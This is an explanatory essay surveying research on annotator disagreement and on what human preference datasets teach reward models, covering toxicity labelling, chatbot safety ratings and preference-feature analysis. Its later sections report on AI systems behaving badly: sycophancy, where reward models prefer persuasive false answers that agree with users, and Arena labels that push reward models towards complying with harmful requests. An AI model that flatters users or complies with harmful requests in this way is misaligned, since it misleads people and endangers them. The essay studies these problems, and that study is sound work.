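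In their later work, Sap and colleagues found that white and Black annotators did not differ significantly in how they rated posts in African American English, in either the 15-post or the 571-post study, though they had expected white annotators to mislabel the dialect. Beliefs and politics had small effects. In the 15-post study, racist beliefs had a correlation of only 0.09 with rating these posts as racist, which is less than 1% of the variation. In the 571-post study, conservatives rated such posts as somewhat more offensive (a coefficient of 0.14) and more racist (0.21). Conservatives also gave higher racism ratings to posts containing a slur that many Black speakers have reclaimed, and this was the largest effect (0.47). The slur's meaning depends on who is speaking to whom, so an annotator who reads it as hostile may have different values or may have misread the post.

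Ratings of vulgar posts fit the pattern of values more neatly, because someone can dislike swearing in public without misunderstanding the post. Annotators who valued tradition more found the vulgar posts more offensive (a correlation of 0.25), as did conservatives (0.17) and people who believe in one correct form of English (0.11).

Goyal and colleagues tested whether people who belong to a group mentioned in a comment rate it differently from other people. They took 25,500 comments from a defunct platform for discussing the news. A third mentioned African Americans, a third mentioned LGBTQ people and a third mentioned neither. The annotators came from three pools: African Americans, LGBTQ people, and a control pool of people who were neither. Five people from each pool rated each comment, which produced 382,500 annotations.

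On average, the pools' toxicity ratings hardly differed. The control pool's odds of giving a more toxic rating were 0.957 times those of the LGBTQ pool. If the LGBTQ pool called 20% of comments toxic, the control pool would call 19.3% toxic. The difference between the control pool and the African American pool was even smaller and not statistically significant. The gaps were larger for threats, where the control pool's odds were 0.71 times those of the African American pool. But the control pool was slightly more likely than the African American pool to label comments as insults.

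Averages across comments can hide disagreements that run in opposite directions. In Goyal and colleagues' data, the control pool's average toxicity rating differed from the African American pool's by at least one point on a four-point scale for about 12% of comments, and the figure for the LGBTQ pool was almost the same. The control pool rated some of these comments as more toxic than the other pool did, and others as less toxic. With five annotators per pool, chance would produce some of these gaps. Comparing two control pools would have shown how many, but the study had only one.

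Two of the 100 comments with the largest gaps show different kinds of disagreement. One described homosexuality as a deviation from normal human behaviour. Nobody in the control pool called it toxic, but everyone in the LGBTQ pool did. The two pools probably understood the comment in much the same way but judged it differently. In the other, the writer sarcastically suggested that a man was "not brown enough" for people to call him a terrorist. All five control annotators called this toxic, and none of the African American annotators did. The control annotators may have missed that the writer was attacking a double standard. A majority vote would treat both disagreements alike, although explaining the comment better could resolve only the second.

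### What a toxicity detector learns

Sap and colleagues tested in a pilot whether Perspective API's toxicity scores, as of October 2021, were closer to some annotators' ratings than to others'. They split the annotators of the 571 posts at the average score for each attitude and correlated Perspective's scores with each group's ratings. For anti-Black posts, the correlation with racism ratings was 0.29 among annotators with more racist beliefs and 0.17 among the rest. For posts in African American English, Perspective's scores correlated more strongly with women's ratings than with men's, and more strongly with the ratings of annotators who valued correct English than with those of other annotators.

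The result for anti-Black posts is suggestive at most. The difference just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.056), and both correlations are low, so Perspective did not track either half's ratings closely. A ceiling effect might also contribute to the difference. If people with less racist beliefs give nearly all anti-Black posts a high rating, their ratings would vary little, which would limit their correlation with any score.

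Goyal and colleagues tested this more directly by training a separate detector on each pool's labels. They measured how often each detector scored a toxic comment above a non-toxic one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On HateCheck, a set of test cases for hate-speech detection, the detector trained on LGBTQ annotators' labels scored 0.79, the control detector 0.75, and the detector trained on African American annotators' labels 0.71. The order reversed on held-out comments from the news platform, where the LGBTQ detector scored 0.87, the control 0.90 and the African American detector 0.91. These figures cannot establish which pool labels toxicity best, because other annotators had decided the right answers in both tests. Goyal and colleagues point out that the people who label a benchmark also determine which models count as the best.

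### Judging chatbot responses

Most of this evidence comes from posts and comments written by people. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, applied the same approach to 350 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. They recruited 123 US annotators spread across racial and age groups and removed 19 for careless work, which left 104 judgements of every conversation. Annotators answered 16 questions about harm, bias, misinformation and related problems, and a single "yes" counted as that annotator rating the conversation unsafe.

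In one conversation, a user proposed looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully promised to be there when the user returned. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) reports that 70% of Black annotators (16 of 23) judged this unsafe, compared with 36% of white annotators (9 of 25). Homan and colleagues chose this example to illustrate the problem, so the gap is weak evidence about the typical conversation. They then analysed labels from 252 annotators from the United States and India on a larger set of 1,340 conversations. They found that race and gender had strong effects in combination, particularly among South Asian and East Asian women. The paper also reports distinctive results for Indigenous annotators, but only ten of the 252 identified as Indigenous, and dividing annotators by both race and gender makes the groups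 small.

Experts' labels differed substantially from those of ordinary annotators. A trust-and-safety specialist also labelled each of the 350 conversations, and five others checked the label. The expert label differed from the crowd's majority vote on 34% of conversations. The expert said unsafe and the crowd said safe on 30% of conversations, and the reverse happened on 4%. These experts write the company's guidelines for annotators, so their labels may reflect its policy as well as greater skill at spotting harm.

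Even a project designed to preserve disagreement has to decide which disagreement to discard. Homan and colleagues looked for unreliable annotators partly by finding people who disagreed with the others unusually often, then inspected their answers by hand before removing anyone. This is a sensible safeguard, but someone with rare and sincere views is still more likely to come under suspicion than someone who usually agrees with the majority.

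In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) extended the question to the training of language models. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each person rated five responses to prompts about gender for toxicity, stereotypical bias, emotional awareness, sensitivity and helpfulness, giving 27,375 ratings in all. The responses came from a model without safety training, which the team sometimes told to adopt a persona, such as an empathetic person or a believer in patriarchy.

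Ali and colleagues write that men rated responses as 18% less toxic than women did. The figure is a difference in odds. If half of women's ratings fell above some point on the scale, about 45% of men's would. The other significant differences, in the same terms, were:

- Men's odds of seeing more stereotypical bias were 21% lower than women's.
- Conservatives' odds of a higher rating were 28% greater than liberals' for sensitivity and 27% greater for emotional awareness.
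- Black annotators' odds of a higher rating were 58% greater than white annotators' for sensitivity and 44% greater for emotional awareness.
- Annotators aged 51 to 60 had 41% lower odds than those aged 18 to 30 of giving a higher rating for helpfulness.

In one study, annotators' politics, ethnicity and country had no significant effect on their toxicity ratings. In the 15-post study, by contrast, conservatives rated anti-Black posts as less offensive, but the two studies also covered different topics. The results suggest that a trait matters mainly when people with and without it disagree about the subject of the text.

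### From ratings to preferences

A gap in average ratings need not change any preference label. Suppose one annotator gives response A a toxicity rating of t(A) and response B a rating of t(B), and a more lenient annotator rates everything lower by the same amount, b. The lenient annotator's comparison is then

(t(A) − b) − (t(B) − b) = t(A) − t(B),

so both annotators choose the same response. Two groups will favour different responses only if the gap between them varies from text to text. Sap and colleagues found some variation of this kind. Conservatives were more lenient than liberals towards anti-Black posts in one study and harsher towards posts in African American English in the other.

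Ali and colleagues tested how the choice of annotators affects the trained model. They paired responses, marking the better-rated one as preferred, and used direct preference optimisation to train seven small and medium-sized models on different groups' ratings. GPT-4o-mini then scored the trained models' responses from 0 to 1. Models trained on women's toxicity ratings scored 0.035 lower for toxicity than models trained on men's. For emotional awareness, models trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher than models trained on conservatives', and models trained on white annotators' ratings scored 0.046 higher than models trained on Black annotators'.

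The effects are statistically reliable but small. Training on everyone's toxicity ratings lowered toxicity by 0.242, about seven times the difference in toxicity between training on women's ratings and training on men's. The emotional awareness results also depend on GPT-4o-mini's judgement. It agreed with two human experts on 85% of a sample of 50 responses, but there is no evidence that it applies the same standard as Black or conservative annotators. A model trained on Black annotators' ratings could get a lower score from GPT-4o-mini and still seem more emotionally aware to Black users.

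Technical choices often made more difference than the choice of annotator group. Ali and colleagues compared three toxicity rating scales. Training on the original five-point ratings reduced toxicity by 0.242, compared with 0.225 for a three-point version and 0.198 for a two-point version. They made both coarser scales by merging the five-point answers and dropped neutral answers from the two-point version, so its smaller reduction may be partly due to having less data. Annotators might also answer differently if they were shown only two options.

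The team also compared five ways of handling disagreement about the same response:

| Treatment of the ratings | Reduction in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | 0.242 |
| Average the ratings, rounded to the nearest point | 0.229 |
| Take the most common rating | 0.158 |
| Keep one annotator's rating at random | 0.146 |
| Keep only unanimous cases | 0.039 |

Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement contains useful information and that majority voting discards it. The amount of data could also explain some of the results, most obviously for the unanimous cases, since annotators differed on about 85% of responses. It cannot explain everything, because averaging also leaves one rating per response and did almost as well as keeping them all. With about three annotators per response and five possible answers, there was often no majority, and the team broke ties at random. Majority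 voting must therefore often have amounted to picking one annotator's rating, which would explain why it did little better than deliberately using a single annotator's rating.

The measured outcome was toxicity according to a single judge, and a model can improve on that measure without reflecting dissenting views any better. These results therefore don't show that keeping every rating made the models fairer to people in the minority.

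### How much a group says about a person

Differences between groups may reveal little about any one member. Inferring an individual's behaviour from a group's average is called the ecological fallacy. *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues, 2023) tested whether group membership helps to predict individual toxicity labels. It used 111,780 labels from 5,002 US annotators, an average of 22 each, on comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan.

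Their baseline was a language model with a separate output layer for each annotator, which learned that person's labelling habits. They then added layers shared by everyone of the same gender, age group, education or sexual orientation. As a control, they shuffled people into random groups of the same sizes. If demographic traits carried extra information, the models with real groups should have outperformed both the baseline and the models with random groups.

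Orlikowski and colleagues found that adding a group layer to the model made no statistically significant difference to its predictions for any of the four traits, whether the groups were real or random. On a 100-point accuracy measure that gives toxic and non-toxic labels equal weight, predictions for men scored 68.0 with no group layer, 67.7 with the real groups and 67.6 with the random ones. The scores for women were 62.2, 62.3 and 62.4. Orlikowski and colleagues also cite Biester and others (2022), who found no significant differences between men's and women's annotations on four tasks.

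The baseline in Orlikowski and colleagues' experiment had already seen about 20 of each person's labels, so the result shows only that demographic traits add nothing detectable to what those labels reveal. Traits might still help when the model has seen none of a person's labels. Gordon and colleagues (2022) did gain from group information in their "jury learning" system, which predicts how a chosen panel of annotators would judge a text, but they compared it with a model that predicted one aggregated label for everybody. Orlikowski and colleagues did not test race, politics or beliefs, and they expect group layers to help more when the comments are about the groups themselves.

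Given those limits, their result is compatible with the others. In the 15-post study, race and gender accounted for 1 to 3% of the variation in offensiveness scores, while racist beliefs accounted for 26%. Ali and colleagues measured how much annotators within each group agreed on toxicity, using a statistic that is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Agreement ranged from 0.33 among conservatives to 0.44 among Black annotators, so people who share a trait still disagree a good deal. Some of that disagreement may arise because the same person can answer differently on another day.

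Recruiting equal numbers of men and women, or a few people from each racial group, therefore does not guarantee developers a balanced range of opinion. Recruiting by belief would come closer, but few companies would want to select annotators by their score on a racism scale, and it is far from obvious that every belief deserves equal weight in the labels. A mixed pool is still worth having, because most of the large gaps between Goyal and colleagues' pools were on comments that mentioned one of the identity groups, and a more uniform pool might not reveal the disagreement about such comments.

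### Asking for an opinion or imposing a rule

Annotators' beliefs can affect a label only as far as the instructions allow. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, distinguish two kinds of instruction. Descriptive instructions ask annotators for their own view, so the labels work like a survey. Prescriptive instructions tell them to apply a rule whatever they think of it, so the labels record one view consistently. A researcher studying what people find hateful needs descriptive labels, while a social media company enforcing its content policy needs prescriptive ones. Röttger and colleagues argue that most dataset creators choose neither, so their labels are no use as a survey and don't encode any one standard. The instructions OpenAI and Anthropic used in 2022 fit this description fairly well, since both gave guidance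 but also asked annotators to use their own judgement.

To show how much the wording matters, the team gave the same 200 Twitter posts to three groups of 20 annotators in the United Kingdom. They chose posts on which earlier annotators had split two to one. The first group said whether they personally felt each post was hateful. The second had detailed guidelines and decided whether each post met the criteria for hate speech. The third answered the same question as the second but saw only a short definition of hate speech as abusive speech that targets a protected group or its members. The team measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance in the same way as the statistic above.

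| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Personal opinion | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Annotators given detailed guidelines agreed with each other far more than the rest did, while those given a short definition agreed no more than those asked for their own opinion. These last two groups also disagreed about much the same posts, which suggests that people given the definition fell back on their own views. This is a problem for projects that define "harmful" in a sentence or two and expect annotators to apply one standard. The posts were unusually contentious, so agreement on an ordinary sample would probably be higher under all three sets of instructions.

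The type of instruction may also affect how strongly identity and belief influence the labels. Sap and colleagues deliberately asked for opinions and found large effects of belief on the 15 posts. Goyal and colleagues gave annotators definitions, explained any mistakes on the screening questions, and admitted only those who answered at least 75% correctly. This training may have made their annotator pools more alike, although the screening avoided ambiguous examples about the groups under study.

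Strict rules reduce differences of interpretation and make errors easier to find, but they leave the value judgement to whoever writes the rules, as a more detailed definition of harm from OpenAI would have done. If the guidelines count every use of a slur as hateful, including reclaimed ones, annotators could agree almost perfectly while flagging many friendly exchanges between Black speakers. A kappa of 0.78 therefore shows that annotators followed the rules, but not whether the rules were good.

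Röttger and colleagues acknowledge that writing prescriptive guidelines means deciding which belief to encode, and that the process can disregard minority views if marginalised people have no part in it. *On the Challenges of Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2023) suggests writing rules that take account of a region's hate-speech laws and current political climate. Such rules would differ between countries and perhaps between governments, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they measure a property of the text alone. *Hate Speech Criteria* (2022) argues for strict rules on the practical grounds that most hate-speech datasets exist to train systems that answer yes or no, and such systems need consistent labels. The need for consistency is a good reason to settle on one answer, though it does not make that answer a matter of fact.

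Annotators still use their own judgement to fill gaps in the guidelines. Röttger and colleagues note that in the 2019 dialect study, prompts designed to counter racial bias reduced it but did not eliminate it. Sap and colleagues add that researchers have found bias against African American English in datasets whose annotators worked from detailed definitions. This is weaker evidence against strict rules than it seems, because Röttger and colleagues judge the definitions in one of those datasets to be brief and partly subjective, and those in another only moderately prescriptive.

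Moving the judgement from annotators to written rules has one clear advantage. Outsiders can read and object to the rules if they are public, but they can't argue with the unstated reasons of several thousand annotators. The 300-page guidelines that Facebook's moderators used became publicly known in March 2021 because a whistleblower shared them.

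## What preference datasets turn out to reward

A single preference label does not record why the annotator made the choice, but thousands of labels together may show a pattern. If annotators choose the more confident of two responses much more often than chance would predict, the labels reward confidence, whether or not the annotators intended this. Such patterns have become fairly easy to find, but it is harder to tell whether they come from annotators' values, tastes, reading of the task or mistakes.

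### Errors that annotators punish and errors they miss

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) began with a list of ten kinds of error, including factual mistakes, irrelevant material, repetition and refusals of reasonable requests. They collected 900 texts, mostly by language models of the time, that summarised news articles, described products or explained how to do something. One group of annotators gave each text an overall score from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important. A separate group marked which errors each text contained.

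The researchers then fitted a regression that predicted the overall score from the errors. The weight on each error is the number of points a text loses, on average, for containing it. Refusals had the largest weight. Factual errors and misrepresentations of the source material had much smaller weights, so a text containing them could still score well overall.

This could mean that annotators cared little about accuracy, but they may also have failed to notice the errors. Factual errors take more work to spot than refusals, and the annotators who marked errors agreed with one another much less about them (0.64, where 1 is perfect agreement) than about refusals (0.94). Four kinds of error, including harmful content, had no weight, but each appeared in fewer than 1% of the texts, so the result can't show whether the annotators minded harm.

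To check that annotators were paying attention, the researchers sometimes showed them a text that the same model had written for a different prompt. Annotators scored these mismatched texts below the alternative more than 97% of the time, and correctly marked them as irrelevant. But they also reported more factual errors and self-contradictions in them, although neither depends on the prompt. Hosking and colleagues suspect that annotators form a general impression of a text that influences how they judge particular errors. If so, asking annotators about separate errors won't fully reveal the reasons for their overall scores, because the impression affects those answers too.

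In another experiment, the researchers used hidden instructions to make models write either cautiously or assertively. They carefully checked 300 texts themselves to estimate the true number of errors of each kind. Ordinary annotators missed many factual errors, and missed more in assertive texts. They reported more factual errors in cautious texts than in texts written without special instructions, although the researchers found fewer in the cautious texts.

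Assertiveness correlated with overall quality scores at 0.68, which corresponds to 46% of the variation. Hosking and colleagues point out that this correlation doesn't establish the direction of the effect, since good texts may sound more assertive. The comparison with the researchers' own checks is better evidence that a confident tone misleads people. An annotator who believes a false claim because it sounds authoritative has made an error, and would presumably lower the score on learning the truth. Labels can therefore reward confidence even if no annotator thinks confidence is good in itself.

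### Finding features without listing them first

A list drawn up in advance can only reveal patterns that someone thought to look for. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026; first released in October 2025) describes a three-step method that finds the features automatically.

1. **Find the differences.** An embedding model converts each response into a list of 1,536 numbers that represents its meaning. The researchers subtract response B's numbers from response A's. They then train a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, to reconstruct this difference from a short list of features. They allow 32 features for each dataset, with only about four active for a typical pair. This restriction encourages each feature to correspond to one recognisable contrast. Its value is positive if A shows more of the feature, negative if B does, and zero if it doesn't apply.
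2. **Name them.** A language model reads five pairs with large values of a feature and describes the contrast in plain words, such as "uses emojis". Another model gets only the description and judges which response fits it better in 300 other pairs. The researchers discard features whose descriptions fail this test.
3. **Relate them to the labels.** For each feature, the researchers fit a regression:

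P(A preferred to B) = σ(α + βz + γℓ).

In this model, z is the value of the feature, ℓ is the difference in word count, and σ is the function from the Bradley–Terry model. The constant α accounts for any general tendency to choose A. A positive β means that annotators tend to choose the response with more of the feature. Annotators often favour longer responses, so without ℓ any feature common in long responses would look popular. The researchers convert β into points, the average change in a response's percentage chance of winning when it shows the feature and length stays the same.

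They applied the method to seven datasets, after removing prompts with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding questions. On average, the features achieved 67% of a full reward model's improvement over chance in predicting labels. The figure was only 30% for HH-RLHF, the comparisons Anthropic released from its 2022 assistant project. The method uses the responses without the prompt, so it can easily miss whether a response suits the question.

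In one dataset, some annotators explained their choices in writing. A language model judged that 60% of these explanations mentioned at least one of the four features active for that pair of responses, compared with 33% for four inactive features picked at random. The features therefore overlap with the reasons people give, though people often describe their own reasons inaccurately.

### What a dataset can measure

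The first two steps show how the responses in a pair tend to differ, without using the labels. These differences determine what Movva and colleagues call a dataset's measurable preferences. If both responses to every prompt were equally religious, for example, no number of labels could reveal whether annotators prefer religious or secular answers. The third step finds the expressed preferences, which are the features that predict the annotators' choices.

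Annotators for two datasets, PRISM and Community Alignment, received the same instruction to start conversations guided by their values. PRISM's responses came from 21 models and differed mainly in style, tone and willingness to engage with the topic. Community Alignment's responses came from one model, which was asked for four responses with diverse values, and they differed more in substance, such as whether they discussed the environment or social justice. The way developers generate responses therefore helps determine which disagreements over values the labels can capture.

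In *Value Imprint*, Obi, Pant and colleagues (2024) directly counted the values in the HH-RLHF dataset. They derived seven categories of values from articles in philosophy and ethics journals, and five researchers sorted 6,501 of its entries into these categories by hand.

| Category | Share of entries |
|---|---|
| Information seeking | 37.0% |
| Wisdom and knowledge | 30.8% |
| Duty and accountability | 9.5% |
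| Civility and tolerance | 7.6% |
| Empathy and helpfulness | 6.1% |
| Well-being and peace | 5.9% |
| Justice, human and animal rights | 3.1% |

These shares mostly describe what people asked about. A question about where to get a flu vaccination counts as information seeking, and a question about buying a slave counts as justice and rights. Neither classification depends on what the annotator preferred.

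The researchers also trained a classifier on the hand-coded entries and ran it on the whole dataset. Justice and rights made up 1.76% of both the preferred and the rejected texts, while wisdom and knowledge made up 33.8% of the preferred texts and 33.7% of the rejected ones. The test could hardly have found a difference, so these figures are weak evidence that annotators were indifferent between the values. Both texts in a pair contain the same conversation up to the final response, and the classifier processed at most 128 tokens, roughly 100 words. In longer conversations, its input may not have included the part that differed.

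Obi and colleagues have better evidence for the narrower claim that the dataset contains few examples in which justice or rights are the main issue. A reward model trained on it would have little data about these issues to learn from, even if the annotators cared deeply about them.

### Opposite preferences in different datasets

The expressed preferences that Movva and colleagues found vary greatly between datasets. For each of five datasets, the table gives one feature that raised a response's chance of winning and one that lowered it.

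| Dataset | Raised the chance of winning | Lowered the chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Advice instead of clarifying questions (+7) | Complying with violent or illegal requests (−14) |
| PRISM | Neutral, formal tone (+9) | Declining to give opinions on controversial topics (−14) |
| Arena | Headings, lists and bold text (+19) | Refusing the request (−31) |
| Community Alignment | Practical steps instead of advice about mindset (+17) | Emphasis on sustainability (−34) |
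| Reddit | Informal language or slang (+7) | Brief reply with little substance (−12) |

To compare datasets directly, the researchers had a language model look for the same general features in 10,000 pairs from each. Flippant jokes helped a response on Reddit and Arena but hurt it in HH-RLHF. An informal tone was a clear advantage in Arena, while in PRISM it had the largest negative effect of any feature compared. Reddit users favoured responses that took a critical stance and stressed harms, but Community Alignment's annotators disfavoured them.

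The datasets differ in their prompts, responses and instructions as well as their annotators, so these results don't show that the groups have opposite values. PRISM encouraged people to discuss contentious subjects such as abortion and religion, and someone who enjoys a joke on Reddit might find one out of place there. Still, developers often combine several datasets to train one model, and a reward model that can't distinguish the contexts will receive contradictory labels about the same feature.

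### Refusals in Arena

The 31-point penalty for refusals in Arena was the largest effect in that dataset. The researchers read the pairs that scored highest on this feature and found that the rejected response had usually declined a harmful or sexual request, while the preferred one had complied. Responses that avoided sexual content also lost 14 points, and this penalty remained after the researchers removed every pair containing an explicit refusal.

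Arena's visitors write their own prompts, so the person voting often wanted the content and gets nothing from a refusal. Someone who votes against a refusal may simply like the material, or may believe that adults should get the fiction they ask for. Annotators in HH-RLHF often wrote harmful requests because Anthropic had asked them to provoke bad behaviour, so they had less reason to want a real answer.

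Movva and colleagues then tested how these labels affect a reward model. They reversed the labels on the 1,000 Arena pairs with the highest values of the refusal feature and trained a reward model on the altered dataset. Its accuracy on the safety questions in RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models, rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, where random guessing would score 25%. Changes in accuracy on other subjects, including mathematics and following instructions, were within the margin of error.

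This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because the researchers changed the labels and observed the effect. It shows that a small number of labels made the reward model favour unsafe answers, but not that those labels were mistaken. Movva and colleagues call them misaligned, and for the worst requests few people would disagree. But one of their published examples is a request for a darkly comic interview with a plane-crash survivor who has apparently eaten the other passengers, and people could reasonably disagree about whether a model should refuse it. Reversing the label replaces the visitor's value judgement with the researchers', and RewardBench 2 also reflects its authors' judgements about when to refuse.

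The choice also affects public rankings of models, since Arena calculates them from the same votes. Reversing the 1,000 labels moved 16 of 30 models by at least 50 points on Arena's Elo scale and raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet by 112.

### Sustainability and relevance

In Community Alignment, responses that emphasised environmentally friendly options usually lost, with a 34-point penalty for sustainability. This penalty is weaker evidence than it looks that the annotators didn't care much about the environment, because 75% of them placed themselves in the political centre or on the left.

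Movva and colleagues conclude that annotators rejected some responses that raised sustainability because it wasn't relevant to the question. When a user asked for elegant outfits for a formal event, the rejected response recommended renting or buying second-hand. When a beginner asked how to build a website, the rejected response began with the environmental impact of web hosting.

Other results for the same dataset support this reading. Responses gained 19 points for not emphasising technological solutions and 20 for not emphasising community or social ties. They lost 25 for offering cultural or spiritual reflections instead of practical details. The annotators probably disliked answers that forced a theme into a practical question, rather than disliking technology, community, spirituality and the environment themselves. Such answers are a natural result of telling a model to write four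 responses with diverse values.

A made-up example shows how this can mislead. Suppose that in each of 100 pairs, one response mentions sustainability. The subject is irrelevant in 80 pairs, where that response wins 10% of the time, and relevant in the other 20, where it wins 60% of the time. Overall it wins 8 + 12 = 20 times out of 100. The dataset seems to show a strong dislike of sustainability, although annotators usually favoured it when it was relevant. A reward model might learn the general penalty and apply it even where sustainability is relevant, such as when a user asks how to heat a house. Movva and colleagues warn developers about this kind of generalisation.

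Relevance may explain only part of the penalty. Its size varied with annotators' politics and country by more than chance would explain. People's values can also affect what they consider relevant, because deciding what an adviser should raise unprompted is partly a value judgement. Someone who worries a great deal about climate change, for example, may think that anyone building a website should hear about its energy use, even if they didn't ask.

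### Agreement with the user

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) also tested whether annotators reward sycophancy, or seeking a user's approval in unwanted ways, such as endorsing a false belief. They had GPT-4 compare the responses in 15,000 pairs from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and agreement with the user's views. A regression on these features predicted new labels with 71.3% accuracy, about as well as a large reward model trained on the same data.

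Whether a response matched the user's beliefs and preferences was consistently among the best predictors of whether it was preferred, though no single feature changed a response's chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points. The labels also rewarded truthfulness. They would therefore train a reward model to favour both, and it could score responses wrongly when the truth was unwelcome to the user.

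Sharma and colleagues used 266 common misconceptions to test whether annotators prefer truthful responses to agreeable ones. Annotators chose between a response that persuasively agreed with a misconception and one that corrected it and explained why it was wrong. They usually preferred the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder to recognise. For the hardest misconceptions, the reward model used for Claude 2 chose the false answer 45% of the time. The researchers had used another reward model's scores to pick each false answer from 4,096 attempts, so ordinary responses would probably mislead people less often.

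The annotators in this experiment didn't hold the misconceptions, so when they chose the false answer, it wasn't because it agreed with them. They couldn't look anything up, and had most likely mistaken a bad argument for a good one.

Agreement can also be the right response, because users are often correct. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) accounted for this in *From Preference Data to Personalization* by having a language model assess whether each user's claims were valid and how strongly each response agreed with them. The researchers then took the percentage of pairs in which the preferred response agreed more and subtracted the percentage in which it agreed less.

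| Type of claim | HH-RLHF | Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested moral or interpersonal claims | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Across all claims, the two responses most often agreed with the user equally in every dataset. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data weaken the simple explanation that models learn to flatter because annotators like agreement. In HH-RLHF and Community Alignment, annotators favoured agreement more when the user was right about a fact than when the user made an invalid moral claim. Arena is an exception, as its largest gap in the table is for invalid moral claims. As with refusals, the Arena voter is usually the person who made the claim.

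The moral categories need some caution because calling a moral claim invalid often requires a value judgement, and a language model made that judgement here. In a sample of 299 cases, the model's verdicts on whether a response agreed inappropriately matched the majority of three of the researchers 92% of the time. This is good evidence that the model applied the researchers' standard, but not that everyone would share that standard.

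If most users in a dataset make valid claims, annotators will rightly prefer responses that support those claims, and the reward model may learn to reward agreement even when the user is wrong.

### Dialect in reward models

A reward model may also have preferences that nobody has traced to its labels. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested reward models on matched texts in African American English and what they call White Mainstream English. On average, the models predicted human preferences 4% less accurately when the texts were in African American English. They often scored these texts lower than the mainstream versions, and they steered conversations towards mainstream English even when the user had written in African American English.

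*The Dialect Tax* (2026) complicates this picture. For each pair of matched texts, the researchers calculated

Δr = r(standard English version) − r(African American English version).

If a reward model scored only meaning, Δr would average zero. For most of the models it did not, but every model favoured standard English on some types of task and the dialect on others. The models also gave higher scores to word fragments found only in dialect texts than to those found only in standard English. This rules out the explanation that reward models penalise dialect words wherever they appear.

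Neither result shows what annotators think of the dialect, because some of the bias may come from the original language model's training text instead of the preference labels. *The Dialect Tax* reports that the bias is not simply carried over unchanged from the original model, but this finding does not separate the effect of annotators' choices from that of the training method. Researchers could separate the two by training several reward models from the same starting point on labels from different annotators and comparing the gaps.

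### From patterns to reasons

Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, tried to recover reasons in a form that people can read. Their method runs constitutional AI in reverse, working backwards from judgements to written principles:

1. A language model reads each pair with its label and proposes rules that would explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output".
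2. The researchers group similar rules and keep one from each group.
3. A model applies every remaining rule to the dataset, and the researchers count how often it picks the response that the annotators chose.
4. The rules that do best become the constitution, and a model tries to reproduce the labels from it.

When a language model derives rules from preference labels, the rules might only reflect its own ideas about good writing. To test this, the researchers reversed all the labels in a dataset of 648 comparisons, derived rules from half of the comparisons and tried them on the other half. GPT-4o matched 61% of the reversed labels when given the rules and 34% without them, so the rules contained information about the labels that the model would not have supplied by itself.

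But Findeis and colleagues acknowledge that several sets of rules may fit the same labels equally well. "Choose the more detailed response" and "choose the longer response" usually select the same response. In PRISM, for example, annotators born in one region unusually favored the model Mistral 7B. The method suggested that they preferred concise answers, in which case the apparent cultural difference would be a preference about style. That explanation rests on only 30 comparisons, with none held back to test it. Findeis and colleagues warn that people could pick whichever explanation of a group's choices suits their prejudices.

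Movva and colleagues compared their method with Inverse Constitutional AI on five datasets, taking the ten strongest features from each method for every dataset. Of the 50 features from each method, 43 of theirs independently helped to predict labels, compared with 28 from Inverse Constitutional AI. Their method also found the preference for unsafe answers in Arena, which Inverse Constitutional AI missed. These are good reasons to use their method for checking a dataset, but a feature can predict a choice without being the reason for it, and using more features doesn't remove this problem.

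Training on preference labels can teach a model any feature that predicts them, whether or not annotators had it in mind, so the distinction hardly matters to a developer who wants to know what the model will learn. It matters a great deal to anyone who wants to know what annotators value, and they can investigate it by changing one thing at a time. Telling annotators about a factual error would show whether they had overlooked it. Moving a remark about sustainability into a conversation about home heating would show whether they objected to the subject or only to its irrelevance. If annotators still disagreed once they knew the facts and understood the task in the same way, differing values or tastes would be a much more plausible explanation.

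## Whether an annotator's answer expresses a settled preference

Explaining a label by error, taste, interpretation or values assumes that the annotator had an opinion about the responses. But an annotator may have had no opinion, or may have formed one on the spot that would have been different the next day, and the interface records a choice either way. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that developers should check for such cases before deciding how to combine labels, because no aggregation method can recover a preference that nobody held.

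### Findings from surveys and psychology

In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse published a study of Americans who had answered the same political questions in several interviews. One question asked whether the government should leave electric power and housing to private business. Answers changed so much between interviews that Converse concluded many people had no real opinion and had picked an answer more or less at random. People give such answers, called non-attitudes, to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Survey results can change dramatically when "don't know" is an option, and annotators don't have that option when they must choose between two responses.

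A constructed preference is one that a person forms while answering, from whatever considerations come to mind. The psychologist Paul Slovic helped establish the idea. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) recounts an experiment in which Nisbett and Wilson asked people to choose among four identical pairs of stockings. People preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one. They explained their choices by differences that did not exist, and nobody mentioned the pair's position.

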